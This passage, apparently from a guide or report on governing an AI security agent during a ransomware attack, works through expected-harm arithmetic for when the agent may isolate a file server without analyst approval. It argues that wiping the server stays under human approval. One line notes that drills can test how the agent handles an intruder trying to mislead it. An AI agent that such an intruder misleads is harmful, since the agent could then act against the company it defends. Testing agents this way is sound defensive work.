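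Whether the software should wait for approval before isolating the file server depends on how quickly the analyst answers. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the attack has reached the server, an unnecessary isolation does 50 units of harm, and encryption does 10 units of harm a minute. If the analyst would stop 70% of unnecessary isolations, asking for approval prevents an expected 10.5 units of harm (0.3 × 0.7 × 50), while each minute of waiting adds an expected 7 (0.7 × 10). Approval is therefore worthwhile only if the analyst answers within a minute and a half. If the security tool detects encryption on the server itself and the probability rises to 95%, the limit falls to about 11 seconds, so the software should isolate the server at once.

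The policy also has to cover what happens if the analyst doesn't answer. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, which is sensible for most work, but stopping isn't safe while ransomware is spreading. The company could name a second person to call, and if neither usually answers within a minute or two at night, it could authorise the software in advance to isolate the server on the weaker evidence.

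Few companies will have enough real ransomware attacks to judge an agent by its record, so most of the evidence in the table has to come from drills. A drill can show how long approval takes at night, whether the reconnection procedure works and which jobs fail without the administrator's account. It can also show how the agent would handle an intruder who is trying to mislead it, but only if somebody plays the intruder.

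Wiping the server is the one action that should need a person's approval almost regardless of how good the software's record is. Once the software has isolated the server, the ransomware can't spread from it, so little is lost if the wipe waits, even until Monday morning, for people to check the backups and copy the evidence.
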